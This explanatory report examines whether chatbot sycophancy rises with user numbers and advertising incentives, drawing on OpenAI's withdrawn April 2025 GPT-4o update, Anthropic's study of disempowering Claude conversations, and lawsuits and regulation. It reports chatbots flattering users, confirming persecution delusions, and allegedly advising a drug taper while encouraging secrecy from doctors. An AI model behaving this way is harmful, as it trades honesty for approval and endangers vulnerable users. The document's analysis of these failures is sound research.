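Until early 2026, OpenAI earned little direct revenue from returning users without a subscription. It began testing ads in ChatGPT that February, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had earlier called them an undesirable last resort, according to iXBT's *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). Mint's *OpenAI’s ad business hits $1 billion within 200 days* reports that the ads appear on the free version and the Go subscription plan, which together account for the vast majority of users.

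Advertising has grown much faster than the audience. OpenAI reported that the pilot had passed $100 million in annualized revenue by the end of March. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put the figure at $1 billion at the end of August, and its finance chief, Sarah Friar, put it at $3 billion after the Cyber Monday sales in November. That may have been a holiday peak, since the figure was $2 billion before the shopping season, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). The number of advertisers rose from 20,000 in late August to more than 100,000, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*.

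At $3 billion a year, OpenAI's advertising brings in about $2.50 per weekly user. If the additional users see as many advertisements as everyone else, a 0.1-point gain in retention would be worth about $3 million a year to OpenAI. The same gain would be worth $250,000 to a company with 100 million users and $2,500 to the companion app. In each case it adds 0.1 percent to advertising revenue, so the incentive relative to revenue doesn't depend on size. But a team of engineers costs the same however many people use its work, so OpenAI could easily justify paying a team to look for such a small gain, while the app could not.

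These sums also depend on how much OpenAI earns per user. In April, OpenAI told investors that it expected $2.5 billion from advertising in 2026 and $100 billion a year by the end of the decade, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Says Ad Business Reaches $1 Billion Run Rate* (2026). If it reached that target, 0.1 percent of advertising revenue would be $100 million, more than thirty times as much as now. There aren't enough people for the audience to grow that much, so most of the increase would have to come from earning more per user, for example by showing more advertisements or charging more for them.

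OpenAI says that advertisements don't influence ChatGPT's answers and that advertisers can't see private conversations. This addresses the worry that a chatbot might recommend a sponsor's running shoes, but OpenAI could still make ChatGPT more agreeable in general so that people return and see more advertisements. That possibility isn't evidence that OpenAI is doing so, and people also return to a chatbot because it gives them correct answers.

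OpenAI has also spent a lot to speed up its experiments. In *Vijaye Raji to become CTO of Applications with acquisition of Statsig* (2025), OpenAI announced that it was buying Statsig, which makes software for A/B tests and for turning features on for selected users. OpenAI already used the software. The price was $1.1 billion, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI buys analytics startup Statsig and makes its founder the CTO*. Statsig's founder, who had spent a decade leading engineering for consumer products at Meta, took charge of engineering for ChatGPT.

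OpenAI's purchase of Statsig suggests that the company expects testing to be very valuable, but it doesn't show what OpenAI tests for. The same software can compare how often two versions crash, how often they make mistakes or how many people return. The purchase also doesn't give OpenAI exclusive use of the technology, because Statsig was to keep serving its other customers. A small companion app could rent similar tools, though it would have fewer users to test on.

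### Forces that limit the pressure

The company decides how much weight to give approval. Meta's moderate and aggressive versions differed only in the weight on hearts, yet hearts increased nearly three times as much in the aggressive one. A company with a billion users can set the weight to zero, like the large company in the thought experiment.

Better data may also help a company avoid some kinds of over-optimization. With more ratings, a reward model could learn that people like a warm goodbye at the end of a conversation but not in the middle of one. Han and colleagues list larger reward models and cleaner data among the most promising improvements. But a more accurate model of approval would still favor flattery that people enjoy, and it could allow more optimization pressure. The team says that tricks such as repeated goodbyes put "a hard limit" on how far it optimizes for hearts,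 so a company that got rid of them could optimize further before its chatbot became obviously silly.

Large companies also attract more scrutiny. On August 31, 2026, ChatGPT became the first chatbot the European Union designated under its Digital Services Act, which places additional duties on platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Mint reports that OpenAI had four months to comply with rules that require it, among other things, to identify and reduce risks to users' mental well-being. An app with a million users is far below the threshold, so these rules may restrain the largest companies but not smaller ones that train harder on approval. The rules also apply only in the EU, and they don't specify how much weight a company should give to hearts.

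Paying customers may want accuracy more than flattery. Someone on the $20-a-month plan pays $240 a year, nearly a hundred times what OpenAI earns from advertising per user. In March, businesses provided more than 40 percent of OpenAI's revenue. By November, its president, Greg Brockman, said they provided most of it, according to iXBT. A bank that uses a model to check contracts loses money if the model agrees with its lawyers' mistakes.

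This restrains the consumer chatbot only if the company uses the same model for both markets, or if a reputation for flattery would drive businesses away. But the company could train one version for banks and a more agreeable one for people at home. People can also pay for flattery, especially those who subscribe because they have no one else to talk to.

### Three models of growth

The claim that optimization pressure grows with the number of users could describe at least three patterns. The table shows what each one predicts about that pressure. Exposure grows in proportion to the audience in all three.

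| Model | Effect of growing from 100 million to 1.2 billion users | Which chatbots should be most sycophantic |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | Pressure rises twelvefold | Those with the most users |
| Saturating | Pressure hardly changes | All those above a modest size, about equally |
| Company decisions | Pressure changes only if the company changes its methods | Those whose makers give approval the most weight, whatever their size |

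There is little support for the idea that optimization pressure grows in proportion to the number of users. The money at stake and the number of ratings from rare groups both grow in proportion to the audience, but money affects a chatbot only through the company's decisions, and more ratings don't give a rare group a larger share of training. Tests improve with the square root of the number of users, and the benefit of additional general preference data grows even more slowly.

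In the saturating model, pressure rises quickly while a product is small and then levels off. One simple version is N / (N + N₀), where N is the number of users and N₀ is the number at which pressure reaches half of its maximum. If N₀ is a million, pressure is at 50 percent of the maximum with a million users, 99 percent with 100 million and 99.9 percent with 1.2 billion. These numbers are illustrative, but the shape fits what is known about preference data and about the large successes that companies can find with small tests. The model describes what a company could do with its users' reactions, and a company may do much less.

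The difference between Meta's versions suggests that company decisions explain the most. If so, a chatbot's behavior should change suddenly when its maker adopts a new reward or a new rule for releases, even if the number of users stays the same. Two companies of equal size could also have very different chatbots, and the worst chatbots might come from small companies.

The number of users can still influence those decisions. A larger audience makes it worthwhile to hire engineers to look for tiny gains in retention, and advertising gives the company a reason to keep people who will never pay. Optimization pressure can therefore depend on how a company makes its money as well as on how many users it has, and the start of advertising in February 2026 may have mattered more than the next 100 million users. But the pressure doesn't rise in fixed proportion to the commercial incentive, because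 managers can turn down a profitable change, and they may expect flattery to drive away business customers or bring in regulators.

Evidence from real products is scarce. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude that might weaken a person's own judgment or control over their life. In the riskiest subject areas, the rate of such conversations tended to be higher in months when the subject was more popular. That is roughly what one would see if popularity and harm increased each other, but the paper says it can't separate users' preferences from other explanations. It also compares subjects within one product, so it doesn't show what happens as a product's total number of users grows.

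To tell the three models apart, researchers could ask successive versions of chatbots from large and small companies the same personal questions and record how often each version flatters the user. They would also need to know what each company trained on and measured before each release.

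## What happened when chatbots were tuned to user approval

In April 2025, when ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, OpenAI released a version that flattered people so much that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI published two accounts of the mistake, and journalists later interviewed dozens of its employees. These sources give outsiders an unusually clear view of how user approval influenced both the training of that version and the decision to release it.

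### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI introduced it in May 2024 and updated its personality and helpfulness several times over the following year, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). For each update, engineers test many small changes separately, combine the promising ones in a single model and evaluate it. During training, they score the model's answers on several criteria at once, including correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like them.

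In the April update, OpenAI's engineers wanted the model to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. Among other changes, they added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had reason to think this would help, since a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes how the company chose which version of ChatGPT to release. The New York Times report draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers built many candidates, kept the handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety, and tried those on some users in an A/B test. Four employees said that users preferred the answers from one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

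OpenAI also asks experienced staff to chat with each new version, which it calls a "vibe check". The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to prolong conversations and validate the user. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI's account is milder. It says some testers felt the model was slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Both accounts could be true if the Slack discussion never became part of the formal review.

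None of the checks before release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had published guidelines against flattery and Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users. Managers therefore had to weigh good test results and happy users against their colleagues' impressions, and they released HH, a decision OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

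The company began sending HH to users on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. Complaints started immediately. When one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation, to reduce the flattery without retraining the model. On Monday it began returning users to the previous version, which took about a day. Altman announced on Tuesday that the rollback was complete for free users and that he hoped to finish it for paying users later that day, Fortune reported.

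OpenAI admitted in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let people choose among several personalities. A few days later it added that it would test for sycophancy before each release and treat problems with a model's behavior as grounds for blocking a release, even if the A/B tests looked good. It would also sometimes let volunteers try new versions first, and would announce even subtle updates.

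The public ridiculed HH even though users in the A/B test liked it. The complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users, while the test measured the behavior of a broader group. Users may also have enjoyed the compliments at first and tired of them within days, which would fit OpenAI's explanation that it had paid too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Or most people may have kept liking HH and never posted about it. OpenAI's two accounts include no figures for ratings or return visits after the full release, so they don't show whether most users tired of HH.

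### Which change caused the flattery

OpenAI believes the new reward contributed to the flattery. Its "early assessment" was that the combined changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Memory also seemed to make the problem worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence that it did so in general.

Changes that look harmless separately can have a large effect together. In the earlier invented example of the novelist, with β at 0.25 and a weight of 0.3 on approval, the trained chatbot gives him a flattering answer 10 percent of the time. A change that raises the flattering answer's score by 0.15 relative to the candid one increases this to 17 percent, which a tester could easily miss. Three such changes together increase it to 40 percent. OpenAI evaluated the combined model but had no test for sycophancy, so its measurements would not have revealed such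 a jump.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries are more definite than OpenAI. They write that the company's teams examined what went into HH and found that the teams had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. They don't explain how the teams reached this conclusion. The most direct test would be to train HH again without the new reward, then without the memory change, and compare how often each version flattered people. Neither of OpenAI's accounts reports such an experiment.

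The version OpenAI restored is another reason to doubt that the new reward was the whole cause. That version, known internally as GG, dated from late March and was one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman had complained were too sycophantic. OpenAI kept it because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions. If OpenAI added the reward from thumbs-up ratings only in April, that reward can't explain the flattery in GG. But OpenAI said in its first explanation that it already used thumbs-up ratings to teach its models, so user feedback may have influenced GG in another way.

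The A/B test is good evidence that HH made people more likely to return. But HH differed from the older version in several ways, and people may have come back because it remembered more about them or answered their questions better. The evidence that flattery brought them back comes partly from other experiments, including the one by Cheng and colleagues in which people said they would be more likely to return to a flattering chatbot.

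The A/B test was also a poor safeguard against flattery. If training on ratings had taught the model to please people at the expense of honesty, a test of whether users liked the model would not have been an independent check, because it also rewarded pleasing them.

### GPT-5 and the return of GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. The company cut off access to GPT-4o immediately, and Platformer describes the backlash that followed. Some users found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI soon brought GPT-4o back, but only for paying subscribers.

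OpenAI (2026) later explained that some of these subscribers had wanted more time to move tasks such as creative brainstorming to another model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's style. OpenAI took such feedback into account when it developed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, Fortune (2026) reports. Users of these models can choose a tone such as "friendly" and adjust how warm and enthusiastic the chatbot is.

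OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026. A small group of users begged Altman to keep it, and one wrote that other models could say "I love you" but only GPT-4o "made me feel it". Business and education customers could use it inside custom versions of ChatGPT until April 3, after which OpenAI removed it from every plan.

OpenAI justified the retirement by pointing out that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o on any given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). That figure may understate GPT-4o's popularity, because most users had no subscription and so couldn't choose it. If OpenAI meant 0.1 percent of its roughly 900 million weekly users, about 900,000 people still chose it each day, which would be nearly 2 percent of the 50 million personal subscribers the company reported that month.

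The loudest users complained about flattery in April and wanted GPT-4o back in August, though they were not necessarily the same people. A company that responds to whichever group is angriest could easily alternate between making its chatbot more and less sycophantic. But users may have missed GPT-4o's warmth rather than its readiness to agree. A chatbot can kindly tell a man that his business plan will fail, so a setting for warmth need not make answers less honest, unless the training that makes a model sound friendlier also makes it less willing to correct people.

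### Daily users and "user signals"

Nick Turley, who became head of ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI began systematically tracking use in early 2023. This was controversial because colleagues were used to judging their work by whether it impressed people as research. By April 2025, the share of people who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure of an update's success. OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, said the company pays attention to return visits because they show that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement".

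Return visits are a reasonable sign of usefulness for many tasks, but a person in distress may return for other reasons. OpenAI and MIT researchers surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. Lonely people may use ChatGPT more, so this doesn't show that it harmed them, but a company can't assume that the people who return most are the ones it helps most.

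In October 2025, two months after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, Turley declared a "Code Orange". Four employees with access to the message said he wrote that OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure in its history and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. One goal in the accompanying memo was to raise daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. That month, Altman said ChatGPT could be friendlier again because OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues".

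Altman's own "code red" followed in early December, in response to competition from Google. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, a Wall Street Journal story by Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), reports that his memo told employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". The reporters interpret this as more training on signals such as users' one-click ratings, rather than professionals' evaluations. They write that an earlier shift towards such ratings had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic and also significantly increased daily users. They report that Altman believes OpenAI has dealt with the worst effects and can now benefit from the method.

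Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets* goes further, describing the plan as an attempt to boost engagement even if that meant more sycophancy. The quoted words from the memo don't support that. "User signals" could include a thumbs-down on a wrong answer, or people repeatedly rephrasing a question after the chatbot misunderstands it. Using those signals better could make ChatGPT more accurate.

The two memos are nevertheless good evidence about commercial incentives. Within eight months of withdrawing HH, OpenAI's managers had set a target for daily users and asked for more use of the kind of data that had contributed to the problem. The memos can't show how much weight the engineers then gave to user approval in training, or whether the new tests for sycophancy stopped any release.

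### Disempowering conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?*, a study of Claude by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, is mainly about "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation will leave someone with false beliefs, judgments that don't reflect their own values, or actions they wouldn't have chosen. This is broader than sycophancy, because a chatbot that writes all of a user's messages in a quarrel with their partner may take over the user's decisions without flattering them.

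The researchers used about 1.5 million consumer conversations from December 12 to 19, 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5 first filtered out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and those in which users had malicious aims. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest as "none", "mild", "moderate" or "severe" on each of the three kinds of risk. For false beliefs, failing to correct a mistaken statistic counts as mild, while confirming a delusion about a government plot counts as severe.

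| Kind of risk | Severe cases |
|---|---|
| False beliefs about reality | about 1 in 1,300 conversations |
| Value judgments handed over to the chatbot | about 1 in 2,100 |
| Important actions handed over to the chatbot | about 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases of each kind were much more common, occurring in between 1 in 70 and 1 in 50 conversations. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with under 1 percent of those about software development.

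Claude distorted people's beliefs most often by validating what they already thought. Some users believed that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were persecuting them, and Claude responded to their evidence with words such as "CONFIRMED". Users then often built on its answer and asked for more. In most groups of conversations with this problem, the distortion worsened as the conversation went on. When users asked for moral verdicts, such as whether a partner was manipulative, the distortion more often stayed at the same level.

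These rates are rough. When the researchers checked the classifier against human judgments, more than 95 percent of its ratings were within one level of the human rating, which is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. A program that rated everything "mild" would meet it for every conversation that people rated none, mild or moderate. Small errors also matter, as they do in OpenAI's estimates of mental health emergencies. If the classifier wrongly labeled 1 in 2,000 ordinary conversations as severely distorting someone's beliefs, those mistakes would make up about two thirds of the severe cases it reported. But the first filter missed about a tenth of the conversations with a moderate or severe problem, which would make the estimates too low.

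The researchers also couldn't observe most of what happened after the conversations. In 0.048 percent of them, there were signs that the user had adopted a false belief and acted on it, for example by ending a relationship. In 0.018 percent, users had taken an action that seemed out of line with their values. Several regretted sending a message that Claude had drafted, and one wrote "it wasn't me". The researchers consider these figures lower bounds because people may act later and never mention it to Claude. They did not compare Claude with a friend or a relationship columnist, who might also call someone's boyfriend toxic after hearing one side of the story.

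### How users rated those conversations

In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the baseline, for all three kinds of risk. This is the most important finding for a feedback loop, because a company that trained on these ratings without any correction would tend to reward the behavior the researchers were worried about. Anthropic acknowledges that people who rate conversations may not be typical users, but theirs are the preferences such training would use.

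The ratings fell below the baseline when there were signs that users had acted against their values or adopted a judgment that wasn't their own. This supports OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, because people may recognize bad advice once they have followed it. But the ratings did not fall for people who had acted on false beliefs. They still rated the conversations favorably, presumably because they continued to believe what Claude had confirmed. Asking these people for a rating later would not help.

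Anthropic also tested a reward model that it had trained to reward helpful, honest and harmless answers. On artificial requests, the model sometimes scored the riskier answer higher. A company can therefore have this problem even if it never trains on its users' ratings.

The share of rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk rose between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 that month, but the researchers don't attribute the rise to them. More people may have begun to discuss personal matters with Claude. As the models improved, people may also have had fewer simple failures to report, so personal conversations made up more of the sample.

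Anthropic also says that sycophancy has declined from one generation of its models to the next, though it gives no figures in its summary of the study. The two trends are compatible. If a new model flatters people a third less often when they ask about their personal lives, but twice as many of their conversations are personal, the share of all conversations with such flattery still rises by a third. A study of real conversations measures the combined effect of the model and its users, unlike a test with fixed questions, which measures only the model.

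### Comparing successive models

Some independent evidence suggests that GPT-5 improved on GPT-4o. In October 2025 Common Sense Media, which reviews technology for families, worked with Stanford psychiatrists to compare the two models. GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave advice suited to the condition, but it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. The MIT laboratory that had worked with OpenAI also found that GPT-5 did significantly better in simulated mental health crises, though it still handled feelings of addiction to chatbots poorly. OpenAI says it has since made its safeguards more reliable in long conversations.

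These results agree with OpenAI's own measurements of GPT-5 in difficult mental health conversations, but they don't directly measure everyday sycophancy. A model could learn to respond well to someone who mentions suicide and still tell a man that his sister is entirely to blame for their quarrel. Both comparisons also took place before ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users, so they can't show what happened to sycophancy in 2026.

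OpenAI reduced HH's flattery by changing the system prompt alone, so outside researchers who test a newer model directly, without ChatGPT's instructions, may get different answers from those ordinary users see. Memory can also change the answers. People can now set the chatbot's warmth themselves, so a single score for "ChatGPT" may describe a version that many of them don't use. Researchers would have to test several settings and use long conversations as well as single questions.

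Records of real use would help, but companies hold most of them. Anthropic notes that outside researchers usually have to rely on the companies' own analyses or on public collections of chats, which contain more casual use and may not be typical. In an Anthropic pilot, three outside institutions designed their own studies of Claude's usage data. Similar access at several companies would make it easier to tell whether a change came from the model or from what people asked.

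### Whether sycophancy followed the number of users

ChatGPT grew from 500 million weekly users in April 2025 to 1.2 billion in September 2026, an increase of about 2.4-fold. If optimization pressure grew in proportion to the audience, ChatGPT should have become more sycophantic unless countermeasures also became stronger. The table shows the reported changes in its behavior alongside the number of users.

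| Version | Reported behavior | Weekly users at about that time |
|---|---|---|
| GG, late March 2025 | Too sycophantic, in Altman's view | 500 million |
| HH, April 24–25, 2025 | Noticeably more sycophantic | 500 million |
| GG again, April 28–29, 2025 | Less sycophantic than HH | 500 million |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Less validating than GPT-4o | 700 million |
| GPT-5.1 and 5.2, in use by early 2026 | Adjustable warmth; effect on sycophancy unclear | over 900 million |

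The proportional model fits 2025 badly. Sycophancy rose and fell sharply within a week while the audience hardly changed. By August the audience was about 40 percent larger, and the new default chatbot model was less validating. There is too little evidence from 2026 for a similar test.

One possible defense of the proportional model is that growth did increase the pressure, but OpenAI's countermeasures increased faster. This may be true, and after April the company did have a strong reason to look for sycophancy. But refusing to release a flattering model that users like reduces the optimization pressure itself.

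The saturating model does somewhat better. OpenAI learned that HH was a favorite by testing it on a small number of users, so it did not need hundreds of millions of people to find a version with strong appeal. But the saturating model can't explain why sycophancy rose in April and fell in August.

Company decisions explain those changes more easily, because each change followed a particular release. Commercial incentives could still have influenced those decisions. OpenAI declared both the Code Orange and the code red in response to competition, while ChatGPT was behind its growth target. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) summarizes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI was also having trouble keeping subscribers. A company may therefore be most tempted to please people when it fears losing users, rather than when it has the most. Two memos at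 one company are weak evidence for this, but they suggest that slower growth won't necessarily make a chatbot more honest.

An earlier case suggests that people can become strongly attached to a chatbot even when its audience is much smaller than ChatGPT's. In 2020 the companion app Replika was using OpenAI's technology, and many users fell in love with their artificial friends, according to Artem Rodichev, then Replika's head of AI. When Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote that they needed their companions to manage depression or suicidal feelings. Some OpenAI employees thought it was risky to let Replika use the company's models, while others argued that adults should be free to choose. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, later said that the harm to some users had been foreseen.

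Replika's history shows that OpenAI's staff were debating emotional dependence on chatbots about two years before they released ChatGPT. It doesn't show that training on approval caused users' attachment to the app. They had chosen an app that offered friendship, and many were probably lonely already, especially during the pandemic.

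## Whether correction keeps pace and how serious the harm could be

The last claim in the challenge is that companies can push chatbots toward what pleases people faster than anyone can notice and repair the harm. OpenAI took about five days to withdraw HH, the flattering version of April 2025. Courts, regulators and legislatures have taken months or years, and ChatGPT gained hundreds of millions of users in the meantime.

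### How long each response took

| Response | First sign of the problem | Date of the response | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI withdraws HH | April 24–25, 2025 | April 27–29, 2025 | Return to the previous version |
| Lawsuits over ChatGPT | Adam Raine's death, April 2025 | First filed August 26, 2025 | Nothing yet; families want damages and safeguards |
| US inquiry into companion chatbots | Death of a Character.ai user, 2024 | September 11, 2025 | Seven companies must answer questions |
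| California's SB 243 | The same death | Introduced January 30, 2025; in force January 1, 2026 | Disclosure, a suicide protocol, protections for minors |
| China's rules on human-like AI | Fears of dependence, behind a draft of December 2025 | In force July 15, 2026 | In the draft: warnings about overuse and help for dependent users |

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, died by suicide after discussing it with ChatGPT many times. His parents sued OpenAI for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). On the day they filed, OpenAI published a list of safeguards it hoped to improve.

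In February 2026 a San Francisco judge coordinated the case with eleven others and paused them all until the courts could assign a trial judge, as MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) shows that at least five of the twelve concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. Other plaintiffs say that ChatGPT reinforced their delusions. In October 2026, fourteen months after the Raines sued, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the families, filed three more suits that it expects to join the rest. By then ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, up from about 500 million when Adam died.

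The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer-protection agency, ordered seven companies to explain how they make money from engagement, how they turn users' messages into answers, and how they test for harm before and after release, according to Loeb & Loeb's *FTC Issues Orders to Companies Providing AI Chatbots* (2025). The orders are part of a study, which the agency can conduct without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The agency set no deadline for the study, and DLA Piper (2025) warns that such studies often take years to produce a public report. No report seems to have appeared by December 2026. In September 2026, the agency confirmed a separate investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies. Keith's *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (2026) connects that investigation with systems that act beyond their instructions, such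 as by trying to hack websites. The agency has not said whether it found any violation.

California acted faster. Tech.co's *Landmark California Bill Is First in Nation to Regulate AI Chatbots* reports that two state senators introduced SB 243 before Adam Raine's death. The bill became law in October 2025 and took effect eleven months after its introduction. That is quick for a legislature, but ChatGPT's audience roughly doubled in that time. Operators of companion chatbots must tell users that they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person could think otherwise. They must also have a published protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content and referring people to crisis services. They don't have to start sending the state annual reports on how they respond to suicidal users until July 2027, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 243*.

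China's internet regulator took about seven months to turn a draft into binding rules. The draft covered services that imitate a human personality and engage users emotionally. It would have required providers to assess how dependent their users were, intervene when someone showed signs of addiction, and remind people to take a break after two hours of continuous use. The final rules may differ in detail.

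### Whether any response reaches the training

SB 243 covers what a chatbot discloses and how it handles talk of suicide, so a company can comply fully and still give user approval as much weight in training as it likes. People can sue for at least $1,000, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, but only if a breach of the law's duties injured them. A man who made a bad investment because of a chatbot's flattery would have no claim under the law.

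An earlier version of the bill went further, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. It required operators to take reasonable steps to stop a chatbot from "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates". It also targeted the use of rewards at unpredictable intervals, the principle behind slot machines. The duties in the enacted law include neither provision.

Even the earlier version would have missed some cases of training on user approval. Meta's assistant asked fewer follow-up questions after it was trained to earn heart reactions, so an inspector looking for attempts to prolong conversations would have found little wrong.

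China's draft came closest to limiting the training itself. It told providers not to make addiction, control of users' psychology or the replacement of human company a design goal, and to get separate consent before training models on people's conversations. The rule about goals is hard to enforce because a company can say it was aiming for satisfied customers. The consent rule is clearer, but it may not reduce optimization pressure much. If ChatGPT's users react to one answer in a thousand and only 1 percent of them consent, OpenAI would still collect 100,000 reactions in about four days, as many as Meta used to train its reward model. A company could also use paid raters, or choose between finished versions of a model in A/B tests, without training on users' conversations.

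The lawsuits could reach further than the legislation because the plaintiffs are challenging ChatGPT's design. Under strict product liability, a company can be responsible for a defective product even if it took reasonable care. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that the Raines argue ChatGPT was defective because it was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. If a court agreed and blamed the rewards used in training, companies would have a financial reason to change them. The families' lawyers could also demand internal records that show how much weight those rewards gave to approval.

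In suits over a shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that ChatGPT isn't a product, according to Field (2026) in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. In the Raine case, it attributes the harm to Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT, as Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* (2026) reports. The most advanced test of these questions was Megan Garcia's suit against Character Technologies and Google over her 14-year-old son's suicide. A federal judge let most of her claims proceed in May 2025. The companies settled before trial in January 2026 and promised new safety features for users under 18, according to Law Street Media's *A New Wave of Litigation Over AI Chatbots*, but the settlement creates no rule that binds other companies.

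American regulators seem unlikely to set rules for training soon. The FTC's chairman told senators that his agency must "not become the general all-purpose AI regulator" (Lima-Strong, 2026, *Transcript*). For now, the commitment that most directly restrains optimization pressure at OpenAI is probably the company's own promise to test for sycophancy and block any release that fails. OpenAI made that promise voluntarily and can change it without outside approval.

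### One update for everyone

OpenAI can correct ChatGPT quickly because it runs the chatbot on its own servers. When it withdrew HH, users didn't have to do anything, whereas a carmaker that discovers a faulty brake has to persuade every owner to visit a garage. But running the chatbot on its own servers also let OpenAI send HH to hundreds of millions of people in two days, before most of the complaints arrived.

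A rough way to compare errors is to multiply the number of users by the weeks they spend with a flawed version. HH was available for about five days to at most 500 million weekly users, or roughly 350 million user-weeks. OpenAI then restored GG, the earlier version that Altman had also found too sycophantic. If GG stayed in place until GPT-5 replaced it in August, about 600 million people used it for some 14 weeks, or 8.4 billion user-weeks, which is 24 times the exposure to HH. Even if GG gave needlessly flattering answers only a tenth as often as HH, it would have given more than twice as many in total.

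People noticed HH because it changed suddenly and sounded silly. A milder tendency could do more harm, because if users regard it as the chatbot's normal manner, nobody may ask for a rollback and it may last much longer.

Growth also requires faster correction. With 1.2 billion users, a flaw causes 2.4 times as much exposure per day as it did with 500 million, so OpenAI would have to find and fix it 2.4 times as quickly to keep total exposure the same. This is true even if optimization pressure hasn't increased.

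A company can deliberately slow its own releases. If OpenAI gave a new version to 1 percent of its users for ten weeks, the exposure would be 120 million user-weeks, the same as about 17 hours of a full release. The other 99 percent would provide a comparison. This would restore some of the protection that gradual deployment used to give, but only if the company measured more than satisfaction and return visits, since HH did well on both. Waiting ten weeks would also put the company at a disadvantage if a competitor released something better in the meantime.

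Central control is also limited when companies publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computer. The companies can release a better version but can't withdraw the copies people already have.

### What a rollback leaves behind

Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old former Amazon engineer with epilepsy, died around February 12, 2026. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the next day. Her parents allege that GPT-4o planned her withdrawal from the drug that controlled her seizures and sometimes encouraged her not to tell her doctors, according to City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper* (2026). The New York Times reviewed her chats and found that she had expressed concern about the plan at least 158 times. No court has ruled on the allegations. OpenAI replied that the model is no longer available and that newer ones are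 better at recognizing when a person may need urgent attention.

GPT-4o was still in ChatGPT only because subscribers had wanted it back. A chatbot's appeal can therefore delay its correction. As people become more attached to a model, it becomes harder for the company to withdraw it, even when the attachment is part of the problem.

A replacement model may also be unsafe. The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide in April 2026, allege that ChatGPT reinforced bleak ideas about life and death over about three months (LBCI, *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib*, 2026). Some of those months came after OpenAI retired GPT-4o. No court has yet tested the family's claims.

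Most of the harm that remains after a rollback is less visible than a death. Someone who cut ties with her brother on a chatbot's advice doesn't get a message saying that the advice came from a faulty version. If she still believes the advice was right, like the Claude users who kept approving of conversations that had misled them, she may never think to ask for a correction. The company also keeps the ratings users gave the flattering version, and may use them to train a later one unless it discards them.

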